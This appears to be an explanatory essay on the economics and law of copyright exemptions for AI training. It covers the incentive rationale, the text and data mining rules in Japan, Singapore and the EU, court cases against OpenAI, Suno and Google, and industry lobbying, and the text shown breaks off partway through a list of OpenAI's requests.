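# Copyright exemptions for AI training: the incentive argument and the AI race argument

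## Why copyright exists and what a training exemption changes

Copyright lets an author, or anyone who has bought the right from the author, stop other people from copying a work. It covers books, songs, films, photographs, news articles and software. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models train them on enormous numbers of such works. Training means running data through a model and adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its answers, and it requires copying the works in the data. Copying normally requires the owner's permission, which the owner can charge for. Developers have asked legislatures and courts to allow training without permission or payment. A statute or court ruling that allows this is an exemption.

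Defenders of exemptions make two main arguments. The first is that copyright exists to get new works made, so it should not restrict uses that don't harm the supply of new works, and that training is such a use. The second is that a country that makes its AI developers pay will lose the AI race, above all to China. The first argument draws on an economic theory much older than AI, and its strength depends largely on what that theory establishes.

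### Paying for the first copy

Economists call a poem a non-rival good because any number of people can read it without leaving less for others. A poem is also hard to keep from people who have not paid, since anyone with a copy can make another.

Landes and Posner (1989), in *An Economic Analysis of Copyright Law*, worked out what follows for authors. They divide the cost of a book into two parts. The first-copy cost (their own term is "cost of expression") consists mainly of the author's time and the publisher's spending on finding, editing and typesetting the manuscript. It is the same whether the book sells ten copies or a million. The rest, for printing, binding and distribution, grows with every copy. To keep things simple they treat author and publisher as one person. Write F for the first-copy cost, c for the cost of making one more copy, p for the price and n for the number of copies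 the author expects to sell. The book is then worth writing when

(p − c) × n ≥ F

Suppose that anyone may copy the book. A rival buys one copy and prints more. It has no F to recover, so any price above c brings a profit. Competition pushes p down towards c, the left-hand side shrinks towards zero, and an author who foresees this does not write the book. Uncertainty makes the problem worse, because authors spend F before anyone knows whether the book will sell. Revenue from the successful books has to cover the failures too, while a copier can wait and copy only the successes.

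The incentive argument dates back to at least 1586, when the Stationers, the London publishing guild, warned in a petition that without exclusive rights "no books at all should be printed" (Lunney, 2026, *Reflections on the Use and Misuse of Economic Analysis in Copyright*).

Exclusive rights deal with the problem by letting the owner hold p above c, but readers who would have paid c and will not pay p go without, and nobody gains from their loss. The United States gave foreign authors no copyright until 1891, and Varian (2005), in *Copying and Copyright*, reports that in 1843 Dickens's *A Christmas Carol* sold there for six cents, against $2.50 in England. Format probably explains part of the gap, because the English edition was a bound book and the American one was a pamphlet or newspaper printing. Estimates of the effect on modern prices vary. Lunney puts it at five to six dollars for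 a popular novel in print and more than nine for a digital one. An article from the Cato Institute reports two results for books, depending on how titles are weighted.

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) describes the dilemma for information in general, though its subject is invention. Once information exists, society does best if everyone can have it for no more than the cost of passing it on, but at that price nobody has a reason to invest in producing it. Property rights supply that reason, but exactly to the extent that they succeed, people use the information too little. Arrow thought the dilemma could be avoided in an ideal socialist economy, where the inventor's reward would be entirely separate from what users pay. Grants, salaries and prizes already work this way in market economies, on a smaller scale.

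Copyright also imposes costs on other authors, because they borrow from earlier works. Novelists borrow characters, situations and plot devices, and composers borrow chord progressions. Landes and Posner argue that beyond some level, stronger protection raises the cost of creating later works so much that fewer of them appear. Since every author both borrows from others and is borrowed from, authors should want limits on copyright. Landes and Posner use this argument to explain why copyright protects a work's expression but not its ideas, and why US law excuses some unlicensed copying as fair use. A developer who trains a model on novels also borrows from earlier works, but on a scale that nobody had in mind when Landes and Posner wrote in 1989.

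The incentive rationale is the view that copyright exists to make creating new works financially worthwhile and should extend no further than that purpose requires. This view is well grounded in American law. The Constitution lets Congress grant exclusive rights in order "to promote the Progress of Science and useful Arts", and the Supreme Court held in 1991 that rewarding authors' labour is not copyright's primary objective. Both passages appear in the Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), a brief in the copyright litigation against OpenAI.

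Copyright also has justifications other than incentives. One is that authors own what their labour produces, and another is that a work is an extension of its maker's personality. Liebowitz (2012) argues from fairness that a policy of pure efficiency would treat the people who create copyrighted works worse than workers in other industries. Fisher (1988) complained that American fair use law drew on four different philosophical traditions at once, which made its results hard to predict. Someone who accepts one of these justifications can object to unpaid training even if it doesn't reduce the number of books written, but someone who accepts only the incentive rationale cannot.

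### How much protection authors need

The theory shows that authors need some way to recover the first-copy cost, but it doesn't establish whether they need copyright to do so, or how much. Economists have been arguing about that since at least the 1930s.

According to Varian, the British economist Arnold Plant claimed in 1934 that some English authors earned more from American sales, where they had no copyright, than from English sales, where they did. American publishers paid well-known writers for advance copies because the first to print had a few days' lead over everyone else. The evidence for this claim is narrow. Liebowitz (2015), in *Paradise Lost?*, traced it largely to Plant's reading of an 1878 Royal Commission report. For a later version of the paper, *Paradise Lost or Fantasy Island?* (2016), he examined payments by leading American publishers that earlier writers had not looked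 at. These authors also had copyright at home, so their American income is weak evidence of what they would have written with no protected market at all.

Breyer (1970) was more cautious in *The Uneasy Case for Copyright*. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote it while Congress was considering longer terms and wider protection against photocopying and the copying of computer programs. He could not conclude that copyright in books should be abolished, but he argued that extending it was unnecessary and would do harm. Much of his analysis depended on the book trade of the day, including a copying publisher's warehousing and shipping costs. Abramowicz (2012) considers this a strength, because Breyer's lasting point is that the economics of copyright supports firm conclusions only about particular markets. The same caution applies to a training exemption, which may affect stock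 photographs, news reports and literary novels differently.

Landes and Posner accepted the sceptics' observations that copies may be inferior, that the original publisher has a head start, that contracts can restrain some copying, and that many authors gain in other ways, as when a professor who publishes earns a higher salary. But they thought these obstacles to copying were easy to exaggerate, and they noted that technology was weakening several of them. Copies were already quicker to make and closer to perfect in 1989, and digital copies are instant and identical.

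Lunney's recent review is closer to Breyer's view. He points out that lawyers would write briefs and scientists would publish grant-supported research without copyright, and that when file sharing made recorded music free, sales fell sharply but not to zero. He also doubts that copyright is an efficient way to pay the authors who need payment in order to write. In the United Kingdom, the top ten per cent of literary authors receive seventy per cent of royalty income. Because copyright applies to every work alike, most of any extra revenue goes to people who would have written anyway. Lunney thinks the evidence, on balance, tends to favour less copyright than exists today, but he acknowledges that no study settles whether society would be better off with less. If he is right, nobody can deduce from theory alone whether authors need training fees.

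### What free copying proves

A training run leaves every book it uses intact and still on sale, and another digital copy costs almost nothing to make. On Arrow's reasoning, this is a real argument for pricing existing works near zero, because the copy itself takes nothing from anybody, so whatever the developer gains from it is a gain to society.

The non-rivalry argument applies only to works that already exist, however, and leaves open who funds new ones. If non-rivalry were enough to excuse the developer, it would also excuse a reader who downloads a novel without paying, since that takes nothing away from other readers either. The author would then have no way to recover F. Anyone who wants to exempt training while keeping copyright for readers must also show that training does not reduce the income from which authors recover their costs. This is an empirical question, and the answer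 may well differ between kinds of work.

Lunney points out that a change in copyright law affects two different sets of works, whereas the usual account, as in Macaulay in 1841 and Landes and Posner in 1989, weighs the incentive to create a work against access to that same work. Authors make marginal works only if they expect a good enough return, while the rest would exist anyway. A training exemption therefore deprives the public of the value of the marginal works that authors decide not to make, but it makes everything else cheaper to use.

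### Works already published

Most of the works that developers want to copy already exist, so a training exemption passed now cannot weaken the incentive their authors had to create them. Economists have applied the same reasoning to copyright extensions. In 1998 Congress added twenty years to copyright terms, for existing works as well as new ones. Varian, one of seventeen economists who argued in 2002 that the economic benefits of the extension were trivial, writes that lengthening the term of existing works makes no economic sense, because what matters is the incentive present when the author creates the work. *Seventeen Famous Economists Weigh in on Copyright*, a discussion of their position, gives the same reason: extension "cannot reach back in time to bring forth additional work".

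Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed what happens when a government reasons this way every time. Once an invention exists, for example, the efficient policy is to refuse the patent and let everyone use it. Inventors can see that the same will be true of later inventions, so they stop investing. Similarly, the government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, but people know it will pay for dams once the houses are up, so they build. In both cases, the best policy at the moment of decision is bad as a standing rule, because people act on what they expect the government to do later.

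An author deciding today whether to start a book that will come out in two years is in the inventor's position. If developers may train freely on published works on the ground that they are already written, the author can expect the same reason to be applied to the new book once it is out. A statute limited to works published before a fixed date would do less damage, provided authors believed that the date would not be moved later.

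The expectation matters more when the money at stake is larger and would arrive sooner. The twenty-year extension of 1998 was worth almost nothing to a working author because it was so far off. Varian calculates that, at an interest rate of seven per cent, it was worth about 0.33 per cent of the value of the first eighty years of protection. Competition from AI systems would reduce a book's income in its first years on sale, when most books earn most of their money, so even a small percentage lost then would matter far more than a large percentage lost eighty years later.

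### Copying for training and competing with authors

The Department of Justice describes the making of a language model in stages, each of which may raise its own legal questions. Developers first collect and store a vast amount of content. They then make further copies to feed the works through the model. This process converts the text into numbers that represent words and the relations between them, and the model learns from those numbers to predict what comes next. In the output stage, the finished model answers users' requests.

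Permission to copy works for training does not by itself settle how a developer may obtain them. A developer can buy and scan books, scrape the open web, or download from a shadow library, a website that distributes books or papers without the owners' permission. An exemption can cover the copy made for training but leave the developer liable for the download.

More familiar rules govern outputs. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) explains that an output infringes only if it is substantially similar to the protected expression in an existing work. Models sometimes memorise and reproduce passages of their training data, but most outputs are not close enough to any one work to infringe, and nobody owns a style. A model can therefore write a passable thriller in a well-known style, and readers may buy it instead of a human author's thriller, without anyone breaking the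 law. Sales that authors lose because buyers choose AI outputs instead are called losses from substitution.

An example with invented figures separates the effects. A book will cost its author 40,000 in time, and the author expects to earn 50,000 from it. If AI output takes 10 per cent of those earnings, 45,000 remains and the author writes the book. If it takes 30 per cent, only 35,000 remains and the author does something else. If developers also had to pay the author 3,000 to train on the book, the total in the second case would rise to 38,000, which is still less than the book's cost.

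| Earnings lost to substitution | Left from sales | With a 3,000 training fee | Does the author write the book? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 53,000 | Yes, with or without the fee |
| 10% | 45,000 | 48,000 | Yes, with or without the fee |
| 25% | 37,500 | 40,500 | Only with the fee |
| 30% | 35,000 | 38,000 | No, even with the fee |

The fee affects whether the author writes the book only if substitution is between 20 and 26 per cent. Below that range, the author would write it without the fee. Above it, the fee is too small; at 30 per cent, the author would need at least 5,000. The range would be different for another book or fee, but a fair payment can still have no effect on whether a work exists.

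Copying for training and competition from AI output are separate causes of loss, and either can occur without the other. A developer who copies the book to build a spelling checker takes no sales from the author, who loses at most the licence fee. A model trained entirely on other people's novels, all licensed or out of copyright, could still take 30 per cent of the author's earnings, and a rule against unlicensed copying would not help. The two causes are linked, however, because if owners in general could refuse permission or charge a great deal, developers might build weaker models or charge more for them, and AI output would then displace fewer sales. A ban on unlicensed training is therefore an indirect way to reduce competition from AI output, and its effect depends on how good a model developers can build from the works they can still use. Economists have begun to model and measure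 these effects.

### Kinds of exemption

Several legislatures have dealt with AI training through rules on text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text, images or other data to extract patterns. A text and data mining exception is a statutory rule that allows copying for this purpose without the copyright owner's permission. Existing and proposed exceptions differ mainly in what they still let the owner do.

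Under an unconditional exemption, anyone, including companies, may copy works for training, and the owner cannot refuse. The developer in the example no longer pays the training fee unless it wants something extra that only the owner can provide, such as a clean, well-labelled file.

An opt-out exemption allows the copying unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. Owners who can refuse can also charge, so a market for licences remains possible. But owners have to act to reserve the right. A large publisher can quickly mark its whole catalogue, while a novelist who has never heard of the rule in effect lets developers copy the work for free. The exemption's effect also depends heavily on what counts as a valid reservation and whether developers can detect it.

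A non-commercial exemption covers universities, libraries and similar bodies, but companies still need a licence. Copyright holders therefore keep the fees from the buyers with the most money. The exemption's weak point is the boundary between non-commercial and commercial use, since a research group may lawfully assemble a collection of works that a company later finds useful.

None of these rules acts directly on substitution. Each decides whether an owner can demand a fee for the training copy, and from whom.

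The American counterpart is fair use, a doctrine that judges developed and Congress later wrote into the Copyright Act. Courts apply it one case at a time, and the statute directs them to consider four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the user took, and how substantial that part was, in relation to the whole;
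4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work or on its value.

Courts weigh the fair use factors together in light of copyright's purposes. Under the first, they ask whether the use is transformative, meaning it adds something new with a further purpose or a different character. The fourth, the effect on the work's market, comes closest to the incentive rationale, since an author who loses that market cannot recover the work's first-copy cost. Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, identify two main theories behind fair use. One is that it encourages people to turn old works into new information or art. The other is that it corrects market failure by allowing valuable uses that the owner is unlikely to license. Because rulings depend so much on the facts of each case, one can work as an exemption for one developer and leave another open to liability,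 and neither developers nor authors get much guidance in advance.

### Two questions for every exemption

Under the incentive rationale, the case for any exemption depends on whether it would lead people to create fewer works and whether developers and copyright owners could reach a deal without it.

Answering the first question requires comparing the world with the exemption to the world without it. Authors' lost income is not enough evidence, because some or all of the loss may come from AI outputs that would compete with them under either rule. Evidence that authors are still writing is also not enough, because the figures do not count books that people decided not to start.

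The second question matters because a bargain would make the exemption unnecessary. If rights are clear and negotiation is cheap, a developer who values a work at more than the owner's price will buy a licence and train on it, and the author will be paid. An exemption would then mostly move money from owners to developers. But suppose a book is worth 20 to a developer, and finding the owner and agreeing terms costs 50. The developer trains without the book, and the author receives nothing. Lunney treats such lost uses as an ordinary drawback of copyright. Training on millions of works multiplies these lost uses, and Dai and colleagues list further obstacles to licensing, including unclear or overlapping ownership and wide disagreement about what a work is worth.

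The case for an exemption may depend on the size of the model. In theoretical work summarised by Liang and Lu, Joshua Gans distinguishes small models, whose developers can identify and license the works they use, from large models trained on much of the web, for which he considers licensing in advance infeasible. Collective licensing, in which one body represents many owners and distributes the fees, could allow more works to be licensed, though a dominant buyer might still pay too little to sustain authors. The case for an exemption is strongest where authors would keep producing work despite unpaid training and licensing is impracticable, and very weak where unpaid training would deter them and a licence was available.

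## Exemptions already in force in Japan, Singapore and the European Union

Before ChatGPT existed, Japan (2018), the European Union (2019) and Singapore (2021) passed laws allowing companies to copy protected works for data analysis. Legislators were thinking mainly of search engines, image recognition and scientists who wanted to analyze thousands of journal articles with software. Developers now rely on the same laws to train models that write prose and compose songs, but the reasoning behind the laws fits those models less well.

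### Copying that delivers nothing to an audience

That theory concerns non-expressive use, or copying a work to analyse it without passing its expression on to an audience. The American law professor Matthew Sag set out its best-known version in 2009, when the disputes were about search engines and plagiarism detectors. A plagiarism detector copies a million essays, compares strings of words and reports a percentage. Nobody reads the copies, so they don't reduce the essays' price or sales, and authors can recover the first-copy cost as easily as before. The detector extracts facts about the essays, but copyright never gave authors a right to sell those facts.

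If the theory holds, authors lose nothing from an exemption for analysis, so no fee is needed to compensate them. The theory holds for a spelling checker, but for a generative model it depends on whether the outputs reproduce the works' expression and whether the author could have sold the developer a licence.

### Japan's enjoyment test

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, in force since January 2019, comes closer than any other statute to stating the theory. It lets anyone use a work, by any means and as far as necessary, when the purpose is neither to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it nor to let someone else enjoy them. The article lists data analysis as one example. Companies may rely on it as freely as universities, copyright owners cannot opt out, and the text does not require lawful access to the work.

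A proviso to Article 30-4 withdraws the permission where the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests, given the nature and purpose of the work and the circumstances of the use. In 2024 the Agency for Cultural Affairs, the government body responsible for copyright, published guidance on how it interprets the proviso and the condition that the use not be for enjoyment of the work. Article 30-4 does not apply when a developer trains a model further on a few works so that it will output their expression, because enjoyment is then one of the developer's purposes. The proviso protects, for example, the owner of a database sold for data analysis, since a developer who copies it without paying deprives the owner of a sale.

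The Agency considers that outputs sharing only a style or an idea with an artist's work do not normally amount to unreasonable prejudice, even if they reduce demand for the originals. This is an orthodox reading of copyright, but it means that the Japanese test leaves out losses from substitution.

### Singapore's conditions on access and contracts

Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 allows developers, including commercial ones, to copy works for "computational data analysis", which includes using works as examples to improve a computer program. They may use the copies only for this analysis or to prepare works for it, and may share them only to verify results or for collaborative research. They also need lawful access to the works, which a developer who bypasses a paywall does not have. Copying from a flagrantly infringing website is protected only in narrow circumstances.

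The Act also voids any contract term that excludes or restricts the permitted analysis. A database publisher in Singapore can charge for a subscription, but it cannot sell a cheap subscription for reading and reserve analysis for a more expensive licence. The publisher can still bargain over access, and may respond by raising the price for everyone or refusing to sell to developers.

The two conditions can conflict, because an owner who cannot forbid analysis may still set terms on who can enter the database and how, and then argue that a developer who breaks them lacks lawful access. The Singapore Academy of Law (2026) addresses this problem in a January 2026 report on reforming the exception, written after discussions with people from Microsoft, the newspaper group SPH Media and the Singapore Book Publishers Association, among others. The report treats access that breaks the law separately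 from access that breaks a contract, covers both direct and indirect contractual restrictions, and includes a part on preventing avoidance. It also covers machine-readable instructions on websites, the use of a work's expressive elements, outsourced analysis and the exception's territorial reach. It examines each stage of model development, from data collection through fine-tuning to safety training and evaluation, none of which the 2021 Act names.

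### The EU's two exceptions

The EU's Directive 2019/790 contains two exceptions for text and data mining, both of which require lawful access to the works. Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that mine for scientific research. Copyright owners cannot opt out of it, and contracts cannot override it. Article 4 covers anyone, including companies, mining for any purpose, but it does not apply where the owner has expressly reserved the right in an appropriate manner, such as by machine-readable means for works online.

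| Rule | Who may copy | Lawful access required | Can the owner refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Article 30-4 | Anyone | Not in the text | No, but the proviso protects against unreasonable prejudice |
| Singapore, 2021 Act | Anyone | Yes | Not by contract; only by withholding access |
| EU, Article 3 | Research and heritage institutions | Yes | No |
| EU, Article 4 | Anyone | Yes | Yes, by an express reservation |

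Which of the EU's exceptions applies has already mattered in court. LAION, a German non-profit, compiled links to billions of captioned images, and companies used the collection to train image generators. A photographer sued LAION over one picture. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the Hamburg court, perhaps surprisingly, applied the research exception, which applies even if the rights holder has reserved their rights. The case is now before Germany's highest civil court.

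The EU's AI Act adds duties for companies that provide general-purpose models. According to the law firm Hannes Snellman's summary, providers must identify and respect reservations made under Article 4 and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. Recital 106, in the Act's explanatory preamble, extends the copyright duty to every provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the training took place. Its stated purpose is to prevent companies from gaining a competitive advantage in Europe by training under laxer rules elsewhere. This directly addresses the fear that strict copyright sends developers abroad, because the obligation depends on where the model is sold. But recitals are not binding on their own, and the Act's duties are enforced by regulators rather than by authors.

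### When the model retains the work

The theory of non-expressive use fails most clearly when a model reproduces its training data. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled on a claim by GEMA, the German music collecting society, over the lyrics of nine songs. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and reproduced large parts of them verbatim in answer to simple queries. The court agreed. HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI* reports that the court found the lyrics were reproducibly contained in the GPT-4 and GPT-4o models, and that this memorisation was itself a reproduction under copyright law, regardless of what the chatbot displayed.

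According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in its models and outputs, disclose the revenue it had made from them, and pay damages. It also threatened fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026).

The same chamber went further on 31 July 2026 in a case GEMA brought against Suno, an American company whose model generates songs from short prompts. According to Conventus Law, a legal publisher, the court accepted that Germany's version of Article 4 covers training in principle, including the copies a developer makes when assembling and converting its data, but held that it does not cover memorisation. The court reasoned that lawmakers gave owners no payment under the exception because analysing a work does not interfere with the owner's own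 exploitation of it, and that this is no longer true once a model has memorised the work. It added that if developers cannot prevent memorisation with current technology, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all.

Suno disputed how much the outputs proved. GEMA had entered the songs' full lyrics with a style and title, and repeated identical prompts between 4 and 176 times before getting a match. Suno also said its model's parameters could not hold even one per cent of the training data. The court answered that GEMA's claim concerned only six works, and that the lyrics determined a tune's stresses but not its melody, so the melody must have come from the model. The court relied on research linking memorisation to how often a work appears in the training data.

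That last point limits how much the Munich rulings can do for incentives. Two of the six songs, "Daddy Cool" and "Mambo No. 5", are all over the internet, so a model's training data probably contains many copies of them. A first novel that appears once in the data is much less likely to leave a recognisable trace. A rule against memorisation therefore protects mostly famous works, which in most cases would have been written anyway, and does little for authors whose decision to write depends on copyright.

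Suno also lost on lawful access. It had obtained recordings by circumventing a technical barrier that stops YouTube users from downloading the songs they can listen to. The court held that being free to listen to a song does not amount to lawful access for downloading it. The ruling can be appealed.

### *Like Company v Google*

The EU's highest court is considering its first case on generative AI, a dispute between Google and the Hungarian publisher Like Company. The publisher runs a free, advertising-funded news site about Lake Balaton, which reported in July 2023 that a singer named Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium there. A user asked Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, for a summary. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that the answer mentioned a 25-metre pool and critics' concerns about the animals' welfare, neither of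 which was in the article.

Like Company relied on the right that the 2019 directive gives press publishers over online uses of their publications, not on copyright in its articles. A Budapest court asked the Court of Justice four questions, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose job is to propose a solution to the judges, gave his view on 3 November 2026.

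The Advocate General advised the Court not to answer the questions about training. He found no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and did not regard training as an "online use" of a press publication, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's Spanish press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in Lake Balaton* (2025) had already called it highly improbable that the alleged infringement came from training.

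He then answered the training questions anyway, while warning that some of his views were provisional. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, proceeds in this order:

1. Can EU law protect owners against training carried out outside the Union? Copyright is territorial, so for any model trained in the United States this issue comes before all the others.
2. Does training involve reproduction? He concluded that it does, and dealt separately with the copies made before and during training and with the trained model itself.
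3. Does Article 4 excuse the copying? He interpreted the exception by its wording, context and purpose, and concluded that as a general rule it does.
4. Does the three-step test require a narrower reading? He concluded that it does not.

The three-step test is a rule of international copyright law that limits the exceptions countries may create. An exception must be confined to certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests. The test binds every member of the World Trade Organization, so it applies to Japan and Singapore as well. The proviso in Japan's Article 30-4 uses much the same words as the test's last step.

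Szpunar's conclusion on the test is the most contestable part of his reasoning on training. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, lists the claims about markets that the opinion relies on, including that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. If owners already sell such licences, a developer who trains for free takes something they were selling, and the theory of non-expressive use no longer shows that nobody loses a sale. But the Advocate General also observed that individual licensing would have considerable transaction costs, and that copyright does not protect against competition as such.

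Both sides' arguments about the licensing market are circular. Developers pay for training licences partly because they fear they need them. If the law lets them train without a licence, much of that market disappears, and one can say either that the exemption destroyed it or that copyright owners were never entitled to it. The incentive rationale avoids this circularity by asking whether authors would write less without the money.

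Wolters Kluwer's *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room* reads the test more strictly and concludes that it constrains generative training more than most participants in the debate have acknowledged. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law*, an academic paper on the same referral, proposes that courts consider outputs that are functional substitutes for the originals when deciding whether an exception meets the test. Under that approach, substitution could narrow the training exemption even if no single output infringes.

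The Advocate General also kept limits on Article 4 itself. Developers need lawful access, and Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EuGH-Gutachten* that this rules out obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites and shadow libraries. Copyright owners can still opt out, according to Rijo's summary of the opinion.

### Retrieval in chatbot answers

When a user asks about the news, Gemini can draw on what it learned in training and also fetch articles from the web to compose its answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The Advocate General considered this part of the case relevant and was considerably less favourable to Google on it.

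He started from the principle that the publishers' right protects an article's expression, not the facts it reports. According to the Court of Justice of the EU, whether a chatbot's use falls within the right depends on whether the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, in particular by circumventing an effective technical barrier such as a paywall, and on whether its answer recognisably reuses the article's form of expression, to the point that the user no longer needs the original. The provider is responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model or if it has failed to take credible and effective measures against them.

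Google had argued that publishers who leave articles freely accessible implicitly license chatbots to use them. Rijo reports that the Advocate General rejected this argument and said that paraphrasing does not by itself exempt a chatbot's answer from copyright law. The dolphin summary still probably does not infringe, because it contained so little of the article's expression.

An answer that gives only the facts may also remove the reader's need to visit the site, and Like Company earns its money from visits. Causing that loss would be lawful under the proposed test. A newspaper that took the facts from a rival's story had to employ somebody to rewrite them and sold the result once a day, whereas a chatbot rewrites them for each user on request.

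The opinion does not bind the Court. The judges began deliberating after it was delivered, and no judgment had been reported by late November 2026. If they follow the Advocate General completely, they will leave the questions about training undecided, and his views on Article 4 will be only persuasive. The Munich judges agree with him in principle that training is generally permitted, but they exclude works that the model retains. The practical difference depends on how many works models retain and whether developers can prevent retention.

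### Who bears the cost of objecting

Whether reserving the right under Article 4 is worthwhile depends on the fee an owner might obtain, the chance that a reservation leads to one, and the cost of making the reservation and checking that developers obey it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a licence for one book is worth 3,000 and that a reservation has one chance in a hundred of producing a sale, which makes the reservation worth 30. A publisher that spends 100,000 on reserving and monitoring 50,000 titles pays 2 per title, so it gains by reserving. A novelist who has to spend 200 worth of time on a single book would lose by it, so her not reserving the right is no indication of whether she would have agreed to the use.

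Opting out can hurt news sites much more. Publishers usually use a file called robots.txt to tell bots to stay away, but Schrepel points to a passage in the opinion saying that Google uses the same bots for its chatbot and its search engine. A publisher that blocks them may lose its place in search results and many of its readers. The Advocate General nevertheless concluded that his interpretation "leaves those publishers in a strong bargaining position", because chatbots need news to answer questions about it. Schrepel replies that if one publisher refuses, a chatbot can use another's articles, but the publisher has no comparable alternative to Google. His objection concerns retrieval, but it also applies to training wherever a publisher cannot block one use without blocking the other.

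What counts as a reservation is also unsettled. Mondaq's *AI and the redefinition of law in code* describes two readings of Article 4, which treat a reservation as either a communication or code. Under the first, a sentence in a website's terms of use may be enough, while the second requires a signal that software can process automatically. The choice between them determines whether developers must read and interpret millions of terms of use or owners must learn a technical standard and keep up with its changes. A signal on the owner's site also has no effect on copies that other people have put elsewhere on the web.

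It is even harder to find out whether a developer obeyed a reservation. Like Company could not show that its articles had been in the training data of the company it sued. GEMA succeeded because the models reproduced its songs, so a developer that ignores reservations but prevents memorisation would leave much less evidence. The summaries that the AI Act requires should help, but they describe collections of data in general terms and need not list individual works. In the Suno case, the Munich court rejected compliance with the Act as a defence to infringement, reasoning that the summaries exist to help owners enforce their rights, not to replace licences.

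### The Lisbon Council's estimates

*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026) compares the rules in the United States, Japan, Singapore, Germany, Italy and Poland, and estimates the EU's additional GDP by 2035 under different regimes. Bartłomiej Biga, an economist at Krakow University of Economics, wrote the policy brief for the Lisbon Council, a think tank in Brussels, with funding from Meta, which trains its own models and would have to buy licences if the law required them.

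He compares each regime with an opt-in baseline, in which developers need a licence for every work. In his central scenario, an unrestricted exception would add €1.2 trillion by 2035, and the present opt-out would add €942 billion, or 79 per cent of the maximum. He calls the remaining €258 billion the price of letting creators reserve their rights. He attributes this gap to transaction costs. When too many owners can veto a use, valuable data goes unused, which economists call the tragedy of the anticommons. He also argues that changing the rules now would devalue investments European developers have already made, and that mandatory fees at an early stage could reduce creators' future revenue by weakening the industry that would pay them.

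The figures depend on an assumption about how much an opt-in regime would slow AI development, which is disputed. Much of the economic gain from AI also comes from using models, and a European hospital or law firm can use one that an American company trained in the United States. Europe would lose the whole benefit from a restriction on training there only if the restriction also kept foreign models out or made them much worse. Licensing through collective bodies would also reduce the number of negotiations, so a separate licence for every work is the least favourable form of opt-in to use as a comparison.

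Biga studies only the copying involved in training and notes that copyright still applies to outputs. He therefore leaves out the sales authors lose to non-infringing outputs, and one cannot tell from his estimates how many works Europe would gain or lose under each regime. He acknowledges that no rule maximises the benefits to both sides.

Among rightsholders, GEMA wants licence fees for training, for outputs and for what users then do with the outputs, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Press publishers, according to Szpunar, object that chatbots use their articles without permission or compensation, and that the resulting summaries may replace the articles and eventually threaten the publishers' viability. Both complaints could be valid even if Biga's totals are right. A policy can raise GDP by hundreds of billions and still leave the people who supplied the material worse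 off, and a GDP estimate is not evidence of whether they should share in the gain.

### Whether permissive laws attract developers

Biga warns that AI firms will move to permissive countries if the EU tightens its rules. If copyright were decisive, Japan should have gained the most, because it has offered developers the clearest permission of the three for almost eight years. There are signs of interest, such as OpenAI opening its first Asian office in Tokyo in 2024, though companies also open offices to sell products. But the leading American developers stayed in the United States, where fair use offered them no certainty and copyright owners were suing them. Suno also did its training there. Capital, chips, electricity and engineers evidently mattered more to these firms than a clear statute. Copyright could still matter at the margin, for example to a small developer choosing between Tokyo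 and Berlin.

In the Suno judgment, the Munich court applied American law to the training in the United States, because the copying took place there, and rejected Suno's fair use defence. By the same logic, a German court would judge copying in Japan under Article 30-4, and might well find it lawful. This advantage of training in Japan would not extend to a model that had memorised German songs and was stored on a server in Germany, or to the outputs that German users received, because German law would apply to both.

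## What OpenAI and Google asked of the White House in 2025

The fear of driving developers abroad also shaped the American debate, with China as the main rival. In January 2025 President Trump made it national policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what an AI Action Plan should contain. It received 8,755 comments by the 15 March deadline, according to Mintz's *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments* (2025).

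### OpenAI's submission

On 13 March, OpenAI (2025) filed a fifteen-page submission signed by Chris Lehane, its vice president for global affairs. The copyright chapter opens with the legal argument that OpenAI's models learn patterns from works without replicating the works for the public, so training creates something new "without eroding the commercial value of those existing works". The argument about learning patterns is the theory of non-expressive use, but the statement about commercial value is a claim about markets, and OpenAI offered no evidence for it.

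OpenAI called the application of fair use to AI "a matter of national security". It took the January release of R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as a sign that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. It reasoned that because the Chinese state backs its critical industries, Chinese developers would surely have "unfettered access to data", including copyrighted data. If American companies had no fair use access, OpenAI said, "the race for AI is effectively over".

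Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI argued that China gains from "copyright arbitrage" when democracies have no statute that clearly protects AI training, as in the United States, or let copyright owners opt out, as in the EU. It said Chinese developers would ignore such restrictions and probably already had the same data, so the restrictions would hold back American labs and do little for creators.

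OpenAI asked the government to do four things:

1. shape international discussions of copyright and AI, and work to stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their rules on American firms;
2. assess how much data American firms can obtain, and whether other countries are restricting it;
3. open up more government-held data, especially if changes in copyright limit what developers can train on;
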